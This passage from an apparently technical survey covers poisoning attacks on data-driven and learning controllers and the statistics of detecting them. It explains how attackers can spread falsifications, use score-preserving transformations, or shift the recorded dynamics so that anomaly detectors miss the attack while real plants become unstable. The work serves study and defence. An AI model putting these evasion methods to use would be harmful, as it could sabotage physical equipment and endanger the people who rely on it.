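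## Statistical theory of detecting falsified control data

The limits on reward poisoning protect a learner only if the attacker stays within a known bound, so operators also need to know what traces falsification leaves in the data. Detection is easiest when the operator knows exactly how unfalsified data behave. The operator can then calculate how much evidence an attack produces, including the minimum that a gradual attack must leave.

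### Evidence in a shifted average

Take independent readings from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation (sd) of 1. To judge a reading x, a detector computes its log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of its probability density under the attack divided by its density in honest operation. If the attack adds δ to the reading, this comes to

ℓ(x) = δx − δ²/2

Evidence is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds of an attack by about 2.7. Altered readings have mean δ and add δ²/2 nats each on average, while unaltered readings have mean 0 and subtract the same amount on average.

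Suppose an attacker wants to shift the average of n readings by D and alters k of them equally. Each must change by nD/k, so the expected evidence is

k × (nD/k)² / 2 = n²D² / (2k)

To shift the average of n = 1,000 readings by D = 0.1 sd, an attacker who alters 10 readings must change each by 10 sd, which leaves 500 nats of evidence. An attacker who alters all 1,000 changes each by 0.1 sd and leaves 5 nats. Spreading the change over more readings reduces the evidence because doubling the change to a reading doubles its effect on the average but quadruples the evidence. The attacker can alter at most n readings, so the evidence cannot fall below nD²/2. This minimum rises with the length of the record, so a shift of 0.1 sd leaves at least 0.5 nats in 100 readings, which is very little, and at least 50 nats in 10,000.

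Evidence of 5 nats means odds of about 150 to 1, but the amount varies by chance from record to record. A detector that raises a false alarm on 1% of honest records would catch the fully spread attack about 80% of the time, falling to about half the time at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The best test uses the average reading, which has an sd of 0.032 and which the attack moves by about three times that. A filter that rejects single readings beyond 3 sd would be almost useless, since the attack raises the expected number of rejections only from 2.7 to 2.8.

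The figure of 500 nats applies when the operator knows which readings to suspect. If each reading is equally likely to be false and nobody knows which ones are, some of the evidence is lost.

| Readings altered, out of 1,000 | Change to each | Evidence if the operator knows which | Evidence if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 sd | 500 nats | 444 nats |
| 100 | 1 sd | 50 nats | 7 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1 sd | 5 nats | 5 nats |

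A falsified reading is obvious at 10 standard deviations from the mean but looks ordinary at 1. An attacker can therefore get most of the available concealment by spreading the changes over 100 of 1,000 readings. Spreading them over the other 900 as well reduces the evidence of tampering by only about 2 more nats.

### Adding up evidence over time

A controller that learns online needs a warning before the record is complete. The CUSUM procedure (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced, keeps a running total of the evidence and never lets it fall below zero:

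W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + ℓ(x(t)))

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test raises an alarm when its running total W reaches a threshold b. Honest readings tend to lower W towards zero, while a bias of δ standard deviations in normally distributed readings raises it by δ²/2 per reading on average. The delay before an alarm is roughly b divided by δ²/2. For other distributions, it is roughly b divided by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average evidence that one false reading provides.

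*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of Gary Lorden's work in statistics, describes his 1971 proof that no procedure detects a change faster than CUSUM when false alarms must be very rare. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), if false alarms may occur on average once every γ readings, the worst-case average detection delay is at least about ln γ divided by the KL divergence. CUSUM reaches this limit when its threshold b is ln γ, so making false alarms ten times rarer raises the threshold by only 2.3.

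Xie and colleagues illustrate CUSUM with a shift of 0.1 sd that begins at reading 500 and is impossible to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 readings later. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at reading 112. The 60-reading delay was lucky, because a standard approximation for a threshold of 2 gives an average delay of around 240 readings and a false alarm about once every 1,000 readings.

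An operator who checks a thermometer hourly might accept one false alarm a year. At that rate, the same approximation gives the delays below for a CUSUM tuned to the size of the bias. The last column is for a Shewhart chart, a simpler rule that judges each reading separately.

| Constant bias | CUSUM | Each reading judged separately |
|---|---|---|
| 5 sd | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 sd | 15 hours | 12 days |
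| 0.5 sd | 2 days | 58 days |
| 0.1 sd | 24 days | 8 months |

A slower attacker can add more total falsification before the alarm. A bias of 0.1 sd over 24 days adds up to about 58 sd, while a bias of 1 sd over 15 hours adds up to 15 sd. An averaging learner that started with 1,000 clean readings would have moved by about 0.037 sd in the first case and 0.015 sd in the second. No constant bias would move it much more than 0.037 sd. The gradual attacker who stayed just inside a moving 3 sd filter shifted the same learner by 1 sd without any rejections.

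This comparison favours the CUSUM because it assumes the operator knows the size of the bias in advance, which a real operator does not. A CUSUM tuned to a bias of 1 sd changes by δ − 0.5 nats per reading on average when the true bias is δ sd, so it tends to fall when the bias is below 0.5 sd. An attacker who knows the tuning can keep the bias below that level for a long time. Running several CUSUMs with different tunings recovers most of the lost performance but requires somewhat higher thresholds.

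### What a moving baseline loses

These delays depend on a fixed reference. Suppose instead that the monitor compares each reading x with a baseline m, then updates m to m + λ(x − m). With hourly readings and λ = 1/168, the baseline's memory is about a week.

When an attacker adds a constant bias δ, the expected gap between the reading and the baseline is δ at first. It then shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ every hour as the baseline follows the false readings. The total evidence is

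(δ²/2) × [1 + (1−λ)² + (1−λ)⁴ + …] ≈ δ² / (4λ)

A bias of 0.1 sd produces 0.42 nats in total, even if the attack continues for years. With a fixed reference, the same bias would produce 3.6 nats every month.

If the attacker increases the bias by 0.0006 sd every hour, the readings stay about 0.1 sd ahead of the baseline, and after a year the bias is more than 5 sd. Adding up the differences to detect this small, persistent gap amounts to comparing today's baseline with the original one. Each difference moves the baseline by λ times its own size, so the sum is the total distance the baseline has moved, divided by λ. The operator is again using a fixed reference and has to decide how much movement is normal. That would have been hard to judge for the Indiana learner, which drifted without any attack.

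### A limit on every detector

Measurements from a controlled system depend on earlier measurements and inputs. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) extends the evidence argument to this case. The controller uses a Kalman filter, which predicts each measurement from a model and the earlier data. Without an attack, the residuals, or differences between the measured and predicted values, are independent and normally distributed. The attacker knows the model and replaces the control inputs on their way to the equipment, such as commands sent to a heat pump, but does not alter the sensor readings.

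An attack is ε-stealthy if no detector that reliably catches it can make its false-alarm probability shrink faster than e^(−εk) over k steps. The quantity to compare with ε is provably the long-run average KL divergence per step between attacked and honest measurements. For example, a steady bias of 0.1 standard deviations in the residuals gives a divergence of 0.005 nats per step.

For a system with one sensor, let V be the mean squared residual under attack divided by its honest value. Bai and colleagues' bound is then

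V − 1 − ln V ≤ 2ε

At ε = 0.005, V can reach at most 1.15, which would raise the typical prediction error in the one-room model from 0.41 °C to 0.44 °C. At ε = 0.5, V can reach 3.15 and the error 0.73 °C. For small ε, V − 1 is about 2√ε, so halving the damage (V − 1) reduces the evidence (ε) to a quarter, the same square law as for the average. If ε = 0, then V = 1 and the filter's estimates do not get worse.

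For a wide class of systems, an attacker can reach this bound exactly. The attacker needs to know only the model and the input that the controller intended to send. Observing the system's state as well does not help.

The proof also splits the evidence into two parts. One measures how far a single residual's distribution departs from normal, and the other measures how well past residuals predict the next one. An attacker who keeps every residual plausible on its own can still leave a pattern over time.

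Since ε is a rate, the total evidence keeps growing. At 0.005 nats per hour it reaches 44 nats in a year, so the attack stays hidden for only a limited time. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) raises this objection and sets a stricter standard, requiring the attack to stay hidden at every later time step. It studies attackers who falsify sensor data, including camera images, from equipment that is unstable without control. If the attacker can estimate the true state well enough, the equipment can leave its safe region while the chance of detection stays as low as the attacker likes. Therefore, an attack that leaves no evidence does no damage in Bai and colleagues' setting only because the measurements there are not falsified.

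*Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (2020) gives formulas for the same kind of trade-off in terms of power spectra, again using KL divergence to measure evidence. These results apply to a running system whose normal behaviour the defender already knows. A designer using data to build the first controller is still trying to learn that behaviour.

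### Testing a log before fitting a model

A designer who does not know A and B must compute residuals from a model fitted to the suspect log, so any falsification also influences the model used to detect it. Russo examined which tests still work in this case.

The simplest test checks whether the sum of squared residuals is larger or smaller than the known noise level allows. Russo proved that falsification independent of the noise cannot reduce the expected sum. In the one-room model, random errors of about 0.1 °C in the thermometer log would raise the residual variance by about 10%, roughly the smallest increase that would be significant at the 5% level in a month of hourly data. The designer has to know the noise variance, however, and Russo recommends combining such prior knowledge with tests that do not depend on it.

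The partial F-test checks whether the recorded inputs help to predict the readings. It fits the model with and without the inputs and compares the squared residuals, and a large F means that the inputs help. In Russo's example, the true system is x(t+1) = 0.7 x(t) + 0.5 u(t) + noise, with random inputs and an sd of 1 for both the inputs and the noise. The attacker replaces every recorded input with a fresh random number from the same distribution. A test of the input log alone would find nothing wrong, but the false inputs are unrelated to the readings, so the estimate of B, the input coefficient, tends to 0 as the log gets longer.

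On the clean log, F was 29 at 100 samples and 233 at 1,000. On the falsified log it was 0.62 and 0.15, well below the value of about 3.9 needed to show at the 5% level that the inputs have any effect. The low F is the warning sign, because the inputs should have an effect. The residual variance also rises by about 25%, because the effect of the true inputs now counts as noise. At 1,000 samples, the falsified log would typically give an estimate of B around 0.035 in size instead of 0.5. A designer who missed the attack and wanted to cut deviations to a fifth at each step would choose K ≈ 14, and the real system would multiply every deviation by −6.4.

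Heavy noise makes the F-test unreliable at 1,000 samples. With a noise standard deviation of 10, Russo obtained F = 0.84 on the clean log and 0.20 on the falsified one. He considers this difference detectable, but both values are far below the threshold of 3.9, so the clean log would also look suspicious. The test would need roughly 5,000 samples to be reliable.

The third test looks for correlation between successive residuals. Each false reading affects two residuals, first as the outcome of one step and then, multiplied by −A, as the starting point of the next. Random falsification therefore makes successive residuals negatively correlated. In the one-room model, the coin-toss falsification of 0.3 °C would give a correlation of about −0.23, six times its chance variation over a month. This test does not require the noise variance, but it is less sensitive to small errors. At 0.1 °C the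 correlation would be about −0.04, which could easily be chance.

### Small changes that show and larger ones that pass

Many studies limit the attacker to a total change that is small relative to the magnitude of the data, but how well the tests detect a change depends on its size relative to the noise. If the readings are around 10 units and the noise is 0.1, random changes of 1% are as large as the noise and more than double the residual variance. That increase is easy to detect with 200 samples.

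This helps explain why a simple test caught the tightly limited attack that Russo simulated on a four-state system with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and 200 samples. The attacker chose changes that made the residuals as large as possible, because large residuals tend to accompany large errors in A and B.

In a second simulation, on 500 samples from the same system, the attacker directly targeted the errors in A and B while keeping the test results close to their clean values. The total change, the sum of squared residuals, the F-statistic and the residual correlations at 25 time lags each had to stay within a set percentage. At 5%, the average error in A was about 2, so the model mispredicts the next step by up to 2 units for some states of size 1. The average error in B was a smaller 0.15 or so, which Russo attributes to the limit on the F-statistic. The attack did more than twice the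 damage of the earlier one, and neither the tests nor a check for outliers revealed it.

The attack requires the whole log in advance, so it suits learning from stored datasets. Russo also favored the attacker by keeping the best of ten attempts on each of ten datasets. Looser limits lowered the average residual but made large spikes more frequent. A designer who knew the noise variance exactly could detect the attack better than the 10% limit suggests. For 500 samples of a four-state system, chance variation in the sum of squares is about 3%, so a 10% change would stand out but a 5% change usually would not.

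The 5% attack is consistent with the evidence floor for the shifted average, because the floor assumes the defender knows what unaltered data look like. Russo's defender must instead estimate A and B from the log the attacker has edited.

### Changes that leave the anomaly score untouched

An attacker who falsifies readings as they arrive cannot tailor the changes to the complete log. Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, asked which changes will pass a residual test whatever data come later.

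The attacker intercepts and falsifies sensor readings while the designer collects data, but cannot alter the recorded inputs and stops before the controller goes into service. The attacker knows the true system, the noise and the detection test. The designer has a set of possible models. The anomaly score is the smallest sum of squared residuals, scaled by the noise, that any of these models achieves on the recorded data. The designer rejects the data if the score exceeds a threshold.

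They considered affine changes, which replace the vector of readings x(t) with T(t) x(t) + b(t), where the matrix T(t) and the offset b(t) can differ at every step. They proved that such a change leaves the score the same for every possible log if and only if it meets three conditions:

- T is the same at every step and b is zero.
- T preserves the noise, in the sense that TᵀΣ⁻¹T = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the noise covariance.
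- Whenever the designer considers a matrix A possible, TAT⁻¹ is also possible, and the reverse.

With one thermometer, the first two conditions leave only one real change, reversing the sign of every deviation from the resting level. A room 2 degrees too cold then appears 2 degrees too warm. A stays the same, B changes sign, and every residual changes sign but not size, so the score is identical. The designer gets K = −4.3 instead of 4.3, so each deviation in the real room grows by a factor of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 every hour.

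If two similar rooms each have a heater, the attacker can swap their thermometer readings. The log then shows each heater warming the other room, and a model fits the swapped data as well as it would fit the true data. Once the swapping stops, each heater responds to the wrong room. If one room is too warm and the other too cold, the difference between them grows by 40% an hour. Restoring the correct readings causes this failure, since the controller would work correctly on the swapped readings it learned from.

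A change of this kind satisfies Huang and Zhu's consistency condition because the same reading always gets the same false value, but a change that drifts may not. Suppose the attacker swaps the thermometers only for the second half of a month, while the designer drives each heater with random power levels that have a standard deviation of 2 kilowatts. No single model fits both halves. The best single model attributes half of each heater's effect to each room, and the residual variance rises by about 23%, which is around six times its chance variation.

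The theorem does not prove that a detector would catch every drifting change. A slow enough drift might change the score too little to cross the threshold, and some changes lower the score, which never triggers this alarm. The theorem also does not cover non-affine changes, including most changes tailored to a complete log. The condition that b must be zero depends on the type of model, since these models lack the constant term that would absorb a steady offset.

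If the noise is equal on all sensors and independent between them, the permitted changes are rotations and reflections of the readings. These rotate or reflect every residual in the same way, so all three of Russo's test statistics stay the same, and more samples would not help those tests detect the changes.

Tsuboi and colleagues tried such an attack on a simulated vehicle suspension with four states and two inputs, and compared it with random errors and with I-DGSM, an earlier method that limits only the size of each change. The designer computed the controller from 15 noise-free samples, with no restriction on A or B. With clean data, the controlled system had a spectral radius of 0.924.

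| Falsification | Total size of change | Spectral radius | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-preserving | 23.17 | 2.674 | 2.3 × 10⁻²³ |
| I-DGSM, large | 21.35 | 1.234 | 22,100 |
| I-DGSM, small | 1.46 | 1.143 | 3,010 |
| Random errors | 16.36 | 0.948 | 60,200 |

The score-preserving attack makes the system unstable, multiplying some deviations by almost 2.7 at every step, but its score stays at zero apart from rounding error. The other scores are large partly because the data contain no noise. With ordinary noise of the assumed size, a clean log of this length would score about 36 on average, and even the small I-DGSM attack would score more than 80 times that.

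The score-preserving attack needs large changes to cause instability. When Tsuboi and colleagues penalised changes to the readings, the spectral radius fell to 1.657 at a total size of 15.55 and to 0.990, which is stable, at 8.99. The small I-DGSM attack caused instability with a total change of 1.46. An operator with any independent idea of what the readings should be would probably notice a change of 23 before one of 1.46. The guarantee also covers only concealment, so a transformation chosen on one log leaves the score unchanged on any other but may do less damage there.

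### Prior knowledge that removes the blind spot

The theorem assumes that the designer knows nothing about B, the effect of the inputs. In the one-room example, knowing that heat warms the room is enough to expose the reversed thermometer. The best model with B at or above zero has B = 0. With the same random heating, its residual variance would be almost half again as large, a difference that would be clear from a month of data. Knowing which heater is in which room would expose the swapped thermometers in the same way.

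Knowledge of A helps less. A designer may know that the system is stable, or know its spectral radius, but both properties are the same for A and TAT⁻¹. Limits on individual entries of A can rule out some changes. For example, if one room is known to lose heat much faster than the other, swapping their thermometers violates the third condition. Reversing the sign of every reading leaves A and the noise unchanged, so only information about B or about the readings themselves can rule it out.

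That information could come from a thermometer the attacker cannot reach, which would also let the designer recover clean data. Tsuboi and colleagues leave to future work attacks on only some of the sensors and designers with more restrictive prior knowledge. If two rooms exchanged heat and an attacker reversed only one thermometer, warmth in one room would appear to cool the other. A designer who required heat to flow from warm rooms to cold ones would reject a model learned from this data, even though the attacker's changes would be smaller than if both thermometers were reversed.

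## Simulations of controllers designed from a stored dataset

Learning from a stored dataset is the setting that best matches a one-shot attack, because the designer computes the controller only once. The attacker needs to access the file only once, can study the whole recording before changing anything, and can coordinate the changes. Several of the simulated attackers alter every sample by a small amount, as a gradual attacker would, but in a single edit.

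### The two-level problem

The attacker chooses the data, and the designer then fits a controller to them. As a single problem, this is

max over D̃ of H(K(D̃)), where K(D̃) minimises L(D̃, K) and ‖D̃ − D‖ ≤ δ

D is the true recording and D̃ the falsified one. L is the loss the designer minimises to choose the controller K, H is the harm K does to the real system, and δ limits the total change. The problem has two levels because the attacker must solve the designer's minimisation for each candidate D̃ to find the controller it would produce.

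*Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* set out this form of the problem in 2021. Ma and colleagues had posed the reverse problem in 2019, which was to find the smallest change to the data that produces a chosen controller. Their version can be solved exactly in some cases. The 2021 version usually has many local optima, and the attacker follows gradients to one of them, so a better search might do more damage than the simulations show.

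In the one-room example, where each hour multiplies a deviation by 0.8 − 0.14K, the real room is stable for any K between −1.4 and 12.9. To make it unstable, an attacker must cause the designer to choose a K outside that range.

### Falsified rewards

Ma and colleagues studied a learner that estimates the rewards and effects of its actions from the recording, then computes the best policy for the estimated system. Their smallest example has two states, and in each the learner can stay or move to the other. Staying earns 1 and moving earns 0, and the recording contains each of the four combinations of state and action once. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 9. Suppose an attacker wants moving to be worth at least 1 more than staying in both states. The smallest change to the recorded rewards that achieves this alters all four, so that staying earns 0 and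 moving earns 1.

They proved that an attacker who can change every reward can impose any policy on a learner of this kind. The gap, which is 2 in the example, is the largest amount over all states by which the wanted action falls short of the best alternative, plus the margin. In the example, the per-sample bound the attacker needs lies between 0.1 and 1.9, the two thresholds that Zhang and colleagues later found for online Q-learning.

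Neither threshold depends on the length of the recording, so collecting more data does not force the attacker to make larger individual changes. Ma and colleagues also showed that, among the attacks that change the rewards least, there is always one that shifts every reward for the same state and action by the same amount. A designer could not detect this attack by comparing repeated rewards for one state and action, because their scatter would be exactly the same as in honest data.

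The attacker can also spread the changes over many rewards by minimising the sum of their squares, or concentrate them in a few by minimising the sum of their absolute sizes. Ma and colleagues tried both in a small maze where the reward was −1 in ordinary cells and −10 in certain others. The attacker wanted the learner to take a shorter route through two of the −10 cells. The spread attack's changes had a norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of 2.64, against 21.61 for the true rewards. The concentrated attack changed a single reward, adding 3.27 to one action taken after the learner had already reached the goal. The learner then took the shorter route because it led to that reward sooner. A designer who knew that every reward after the goal should be 0 would spot the changed entry at once.

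Their control example is a simulated vehicle with four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. The designer estimated the vehicle's dynamics and a quadratic cost from 400 recorded steps. The controller designed from clean data drove the vehicle to the origin. The attacker wanted the vehicle to stop near (0, 1) instead.

| Falsification of the vehicle's 400 rewards | Rewards changed | Typical change | Typical true reward |
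|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | nearly all | 0.04 | 5.6 |
| Concentrated | 10 | 0.54 | 5.2 |

The typical sizes in the first row are root-mean-square values, and those in the second are averages of absolute values. Both attacks succeeded by changing only the constant term in the controller, while the gains on position and velocity stayed the same to about three digits. The vehicle therefore stayed stable but went to the wrong place, which a test for instability would not detect.

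In this simulation, the concentrated attack is probably easier to detect than the spread one, although Ma and colleagues suggest that concentrated attacks may be harder to detect because they change less of the data. The recorded rewards contain no noise, so unaltered data fit a quadratic cost perfectly. The smallest spread attack also fits perfectly, because any part of the falsification that did not fit a quadratic cost would make the attack larger without affecting the designer's estimate. The concentrated attack leaves residuals, because no quadratic cost can reproduce ten isolated jumps. With noise of 1 or more in each reward, a designer would struggle to see either attack. Ma and colleagues did not run a detector.

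### Falsified inputs and outputs

Russo and Proutiere attacked designers who skip the model. One such method is virtual reference feedback tuning. The designer first decides how the controlled system should respond to a target, such as closing most of the difference within an hour. The designer then works backwards from the recorded outputs to the target signal that would have produced them if the system had already behaved that way. Subtracting the outputs from this imaginary target gives the errors that an ideal controller would have seen, and the recorded inputs are what it should have done about them. Least squares then finds the controller that best turns the errors into the inputs:

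θ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ u

Here θ contains the controller's coefficients, u the recorded inputs, and Φ the errors, filtered in ways the designer chooses. The coefficients are proportional to the inputs, so multiplying every recorded input by 3.5 multiplies every coefficient by 3.5, as it did for the designer who fitted a model to the one-room log. Russo and Proutiere proved that an attacker with a large enough allowance can produce any coefficients by changing only the inputs.

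The simulations used a flexible transmission, a standard test problem with fourth-order dynamics, with 512 noise-free samples and a controller with six coefficients. The attacker knew the designer's loss function but not the plant, and aimed to make the controller fit the clean data as badly as possible. Changes to each signal were limited to a percentage of its norm, up to 20% for the inputs and from 1% to 5.7% for the outputs.

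When the designer had excited the plant with random inputs, the attack often made the controlled system unstable:

| Allowed change to outputs | Unstable, inputs changed by up to 10% | Unstable, inputs changed by up to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.3% | 0% | 1.75% |
| 3.7% | 34.4% | 54.7% |
| 5% | 74.6% | 84.2% |
| 5.7% | 75.2% | 88.9% |

These are shares of 512 simulations. Random errors amounting to 20% of the inputs did little harm, so the damage came from how the attacker arranged the changes. With the inputs untouched, one simulation in 512 went unstable at one setting, and none did at the others. Russo and Proutiere concluded that designers should check their input data strictly. Designers can do this by comparing the log with the commands they meant to send.

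When the input was a single short pulse, the results were irregular. At a 20% input allowance, the share of unstable systems fell from 47.1% to 1.56% as the output allowance rose. This happened because the attacker was maximising the misfit, and a badly fitting controller can still be stable.

The highest rates of instability came with the varied inputs, although Russo and Proutiere's analysis suggests that exciting the plant with such inputs protects the designer, since the attacker must make larger changes to move the coefficients by a given amount. Part of the explanation may be that the attacker's allowance grows with the signal. The random input had about seven times the norm of the pulse, so the attacker could make changes about seven times as large in absolute terms. Those larger changes would be easier to see against sensor noise of a fixed size.

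Russo and Proutiere also attacked a method that designs the controller directly from the data matrices. In a noise-free linear system, any weighted sum of recorded steps is also a possible step. The designer can therefore search for weights that make the combined result shrink, then compute the controller by applying the same weights to the inputs. Russo and Proutiere tested the attack on a model of a chemical batch reactor with four states and two inputs, using recordings of 15 and 50 samples. They falsified only the inputs and limited the change to each sample. The controlled system became unstable at very small limits, and these were smaller for the longer recording. Random errors tend to cancel over a longer recording, but an attacker can choose 50 changes that all push in the same direction.

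In preliminary tests that were not reported in full, changes of at most 0.001 to the sensor readings were enough to destabilise the reactor. The designer's inputs had a standard deviation of 1, so few operators would notice a change that small. The method treats the recording as exact, so it tolerates little error of any kind.

Two related studies extend this work to other controllers. Russo, Molinari and Proutiere used virtual reference feedback tuning on the digital replica of the KTH building, which is closer to home heating than a transmission or a reactor is. Yu, Zhao and colleagues published an attack on data-driven predictive control in 2023. This type of controller uses stored trajectories instead of a fitted model, so one falsified recording can affect every later plan.

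### Replacing the sensor readings

In *Stealthy Sensor Attacks Against Direct Data-Driven Controllers*, Anand (2025) assumes a weaker attacker, who can observe the inputs but falsify only the sensor readings, and adds a detector. The detector divides the overall size of the readings by that of the inputs and raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets from short stretches of clean data or from experience with the plant.

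The attacker replaces the true readings with those of an invented plant driven by the same inputs. Because the invented plant is linear, the designer finds a model that fits its readings perfectly. The attacker picks an unstable controller in advance, builds the invented plant so that this controller would work on it, and scales the invented plant's response to stay under the threshold.

Suppose the attacker wants K = 15 in the one-room example. A steady extra kilowatt eventually warms the real room by 0.7 °C, and suppose the alarm threshold is 1 °C per kilowatt. An invented room with A = 0.94 and B = 0.0625 meets that threshold and would return to its resting level in one hour under K = 15. A designer who wants that performance will choose K = 15, which makes the real room unstable. A designer who accepts cutting deviations to a fifth in an hour will choose K = 11.8, and the real room will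 overshoot at every step, but the swings will die out.

Any K between −1 and 31 stabilises the invented room, but only those below 12.9 also stabilise the real one. The attack therefore makes an unstable controller possible but not certain, which is all that Anand's theorem establishes. The controller that the designer's software returns depends on the method and its settings.

The detector responds only to readings that are too large for the inputs, so the attacker can avoid detection at any threshold above zero by making the invented plant unresponsive enough. A second threshold, for readings that are too small, would limit this. A clean record of the house cooling on an unheated night would also limit it, since the invented room keeps 94% of its warmth after an hour and the real one keeps 80%.

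Once the controller is in service, the attacker can go on sending invented readings to hide the real plant's behaviour. This would fool an operator who watches only the compromised sensors, but the attacker would have to keep it up as long as the operator is watching, instead of making a single edit.

Anand also simulated an attack on designers who compute the controller that best suppresses random disturbances. The attacker tries to make the resulting controller perform worse while ensuring that the designer's software still finds a solution. Anand reports that a few iterations of an approximate search were enough to degrade performance severely.

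### Guaranteed damage without a model

*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026), by Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, closed the gap that Anand left. Their attacker makes the real plant unstable under every controller the designer could reasonably choose. The attacker has no model of the plant and does not know the designer's method, only that the designer will choose a controller that stabilises the system in the recording.

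The attacker falsifies the recorded states so that they appear to come from a plant with the matrix A + δI instead of A, where I is the identity matrix and δ is a number the attacker picks. B and the recorded inputs stay the same. For any controller, each eigenvalue of the controlled system then appears to be the true eigenvalue plus δ. If the apparent eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value, the true one must be larger than |δ| − 1 in absolute value. When |δ| is 2 or more, a controller that appears to stabilize the plant therefore leaves every true eigenvalue outside the stable range.

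With δ = −2, the one-room example appears to have A = −1.2. The designer needs a K between −15.7 and −1.4 to stabilise this apparent room, while the real room needs a K between −1.4 and 12.9, so the two ranges do not overlap. A designer who wants to cut deviations to a fifth each hour chooses K = −10, which makes the real room multiply each deviation by 2.2 every hour. Digge and colleagues also proved that 2 is the exact threshold for this kind of shift. If δ has any smaller magnitude, the ranges overlap, and a designer could happen to choose a K that also stabilises the real room.

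The drawback of this guarantee is that the falsified data can look very strange. If a plant is stable without control, all its eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, and a shift of 2 moves them all above 1 in absolute value. The falsified recording must then look like that of a plant in which every disturbance grows. In the one-room example, the recorded temperature would alternate hourly between too warm and too cold, with each swing 20% larger than the last. After fifteen hours the swings would be about 15 times their original size, and the readings would become absurd long before the end of a month.

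Digge and colleagues tested the attack on the same batch reactor that Russo and Proutiere had used, with 15 samples and δ = −2. The reactor is unstable without control, so even unfalsified readings grow. Its fastest-growing mode multiplies by about 1.22 at each step, and by about 1.58 after the shift, which is almost tenfold growth every five steps. Their plots show the falsified readings diverging from the true ones within a few steps. Had the recording lasted 50 samples, the largest falsifications would have been billions of times as large as the first.

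The designer's software found a controller without difficulty, and the system in the recording appeared stable under it, but the real reactor's states grew from about 1 to tens of thousands in 20 steps. Digge and colleagues say that the attack meets the attacker's need for stealth, because the designer receives no sign of a problem. The software gave no warning, but they ran no detector, and a plot of the recording or a limit on plausible readings would probably have been enough to raise suspicion.

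The growth arises because the attacker wants the falsified readings to form one continuous run. In a continuous recording, each reading ends one step and begins the next, so a change to one step carries over to the one after it. Some designers store their data as separate steps, each with a starting reading, an input and a result. The attacker can then change only the results, and the changes don't accumulate. In the one-room example, a deviation of 2 °C that really shrank to 1.6 °C would appear as −2.4 °C. This still changes the reading by twice the starting deviation, but no single reading has to be implausible. If the steps came from one run, the designer could detect the attack by checking whether each result matches the start of the next step.

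Sensor noise made the attack only slightly harder. With random errors of up to 0.05 in each reading, a shift of −2 still made every true eigenvalue unstable. Over noise levels from roughly 1% to 6% of the signal, the size of the required shift rose to no more than about 2.15.

An attacker can cause an accident without destabilising every part of the plant. Digge and colleagues suggest that an attacker who could predict which mode would be closest to instability might shift only that mode, with a much smaller change. This would require some knowledge that their current attacker does not need.

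### Comparing the simulations

| Study | Plant | Recording | Falsification | Damage | Detector run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Vehicle, 4 states | 400 steps | Nearly all rewards by about 0.7%, or 10 by about 10% | Vehicle goes to the wrong place, stays stable | None |
| Russo and Proutiere, reference tuning | Flexible transmission, fourth order | 512 samples | Inputs by up to 20%, outputs by up to 5.7%, in norm | Up to 88.9% of systems unstable | None |
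| Russo and Proutiere, data matrices | Batch reactor, 4 states | 15 or 50 samples | Every input, within a small per-sample bound | Unstable | None |
| Anand | Any controllable linear plant | At least (m + 1)n + m samples, for n states and m inputs | Every reading replaced | Unstable controller possible | Upper limit on readings relative to inputs |
| Digge and colleagues | Batch reactor, 4 states | 15 samples | Every state reading after the first, by growing amounts | Every stabilising choice fails | None |

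The smallest damaging changes came from attackers who knew what the designer would minimise and searched for the changes with the most effect. Digge and colleagues' attacker had to make enormous changes to guarantee a result without knowing the designer's method. Tsuboi and colleagues' score-preserving attack also needed large changes. None of these studies includes an attack that combines a guaranteed result, small changes and a perfect fit.

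The simulations also differ in what the attacker had to know, though less than their descriptions suggest. Digge and colleagues' attacker has no model, but holds a complete recording with varied inputs. Without noise, such a recording determines A and B exactly, so the attacker could compute them just as the designer could. Russo and Proutiere's attacker also sees all the data. None of the simulations tests an attacker who sees only half of the recording or only one of several sensors.

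Apart from the KTH replica, the plants are linear and have at most four states. An unstable controller makes the states of a linear plant grow forever, whereas real equipment reaches its limits. With so few states, searching for the worst falsification also takes little compute. A building with dozens of rooms would give the attacker more signals to alter but make the search harder, and we cannot tell from these simulations which matters more.

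The lack of detectors limits the conclusions most. Many of the studies use a bound on the size of the changes in place of a detector, but Russo's later tests on size-limited attacks showed that this substitute is unreliable. Direct methods make the problem worse in practice, because a designer who never fits a model has no residuals to inspect unless someone computes them separately. In their 2021 conference talk, *Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Control Methods*, Russo and Proutiere listed statistical tests for attacks and trials on real systems as future work.

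None of the simulated designers tested the controller on the real plant under supervision before relying on it. The reactor model takes a step every 0.1 seconds, so in such a test the runaway that Digge and colleagues produced would have become obvious within about two seconds. Anand's attacker could hide it in the compromised sensors' readings, but not from someone reading a separate gauge. The vehicle that stops at the wrong point would pass a supervised test for stability, and the operators would notice the error only if they compared its stopping point with the intended one.

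## Simulations of learners that update while they operate

When a controller keeps learning as it operates, an attacker must falsify each sample before seeing the next, but can adapt to the learner. Russo's attacker, by contrast, had the complete log. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) calls attacks that adapt in this way dynamic, and those planned entirely at the start static. Tsuboi and colleagues' attacker falls between the two, altering readings as they arrive for a designer who learns only once.

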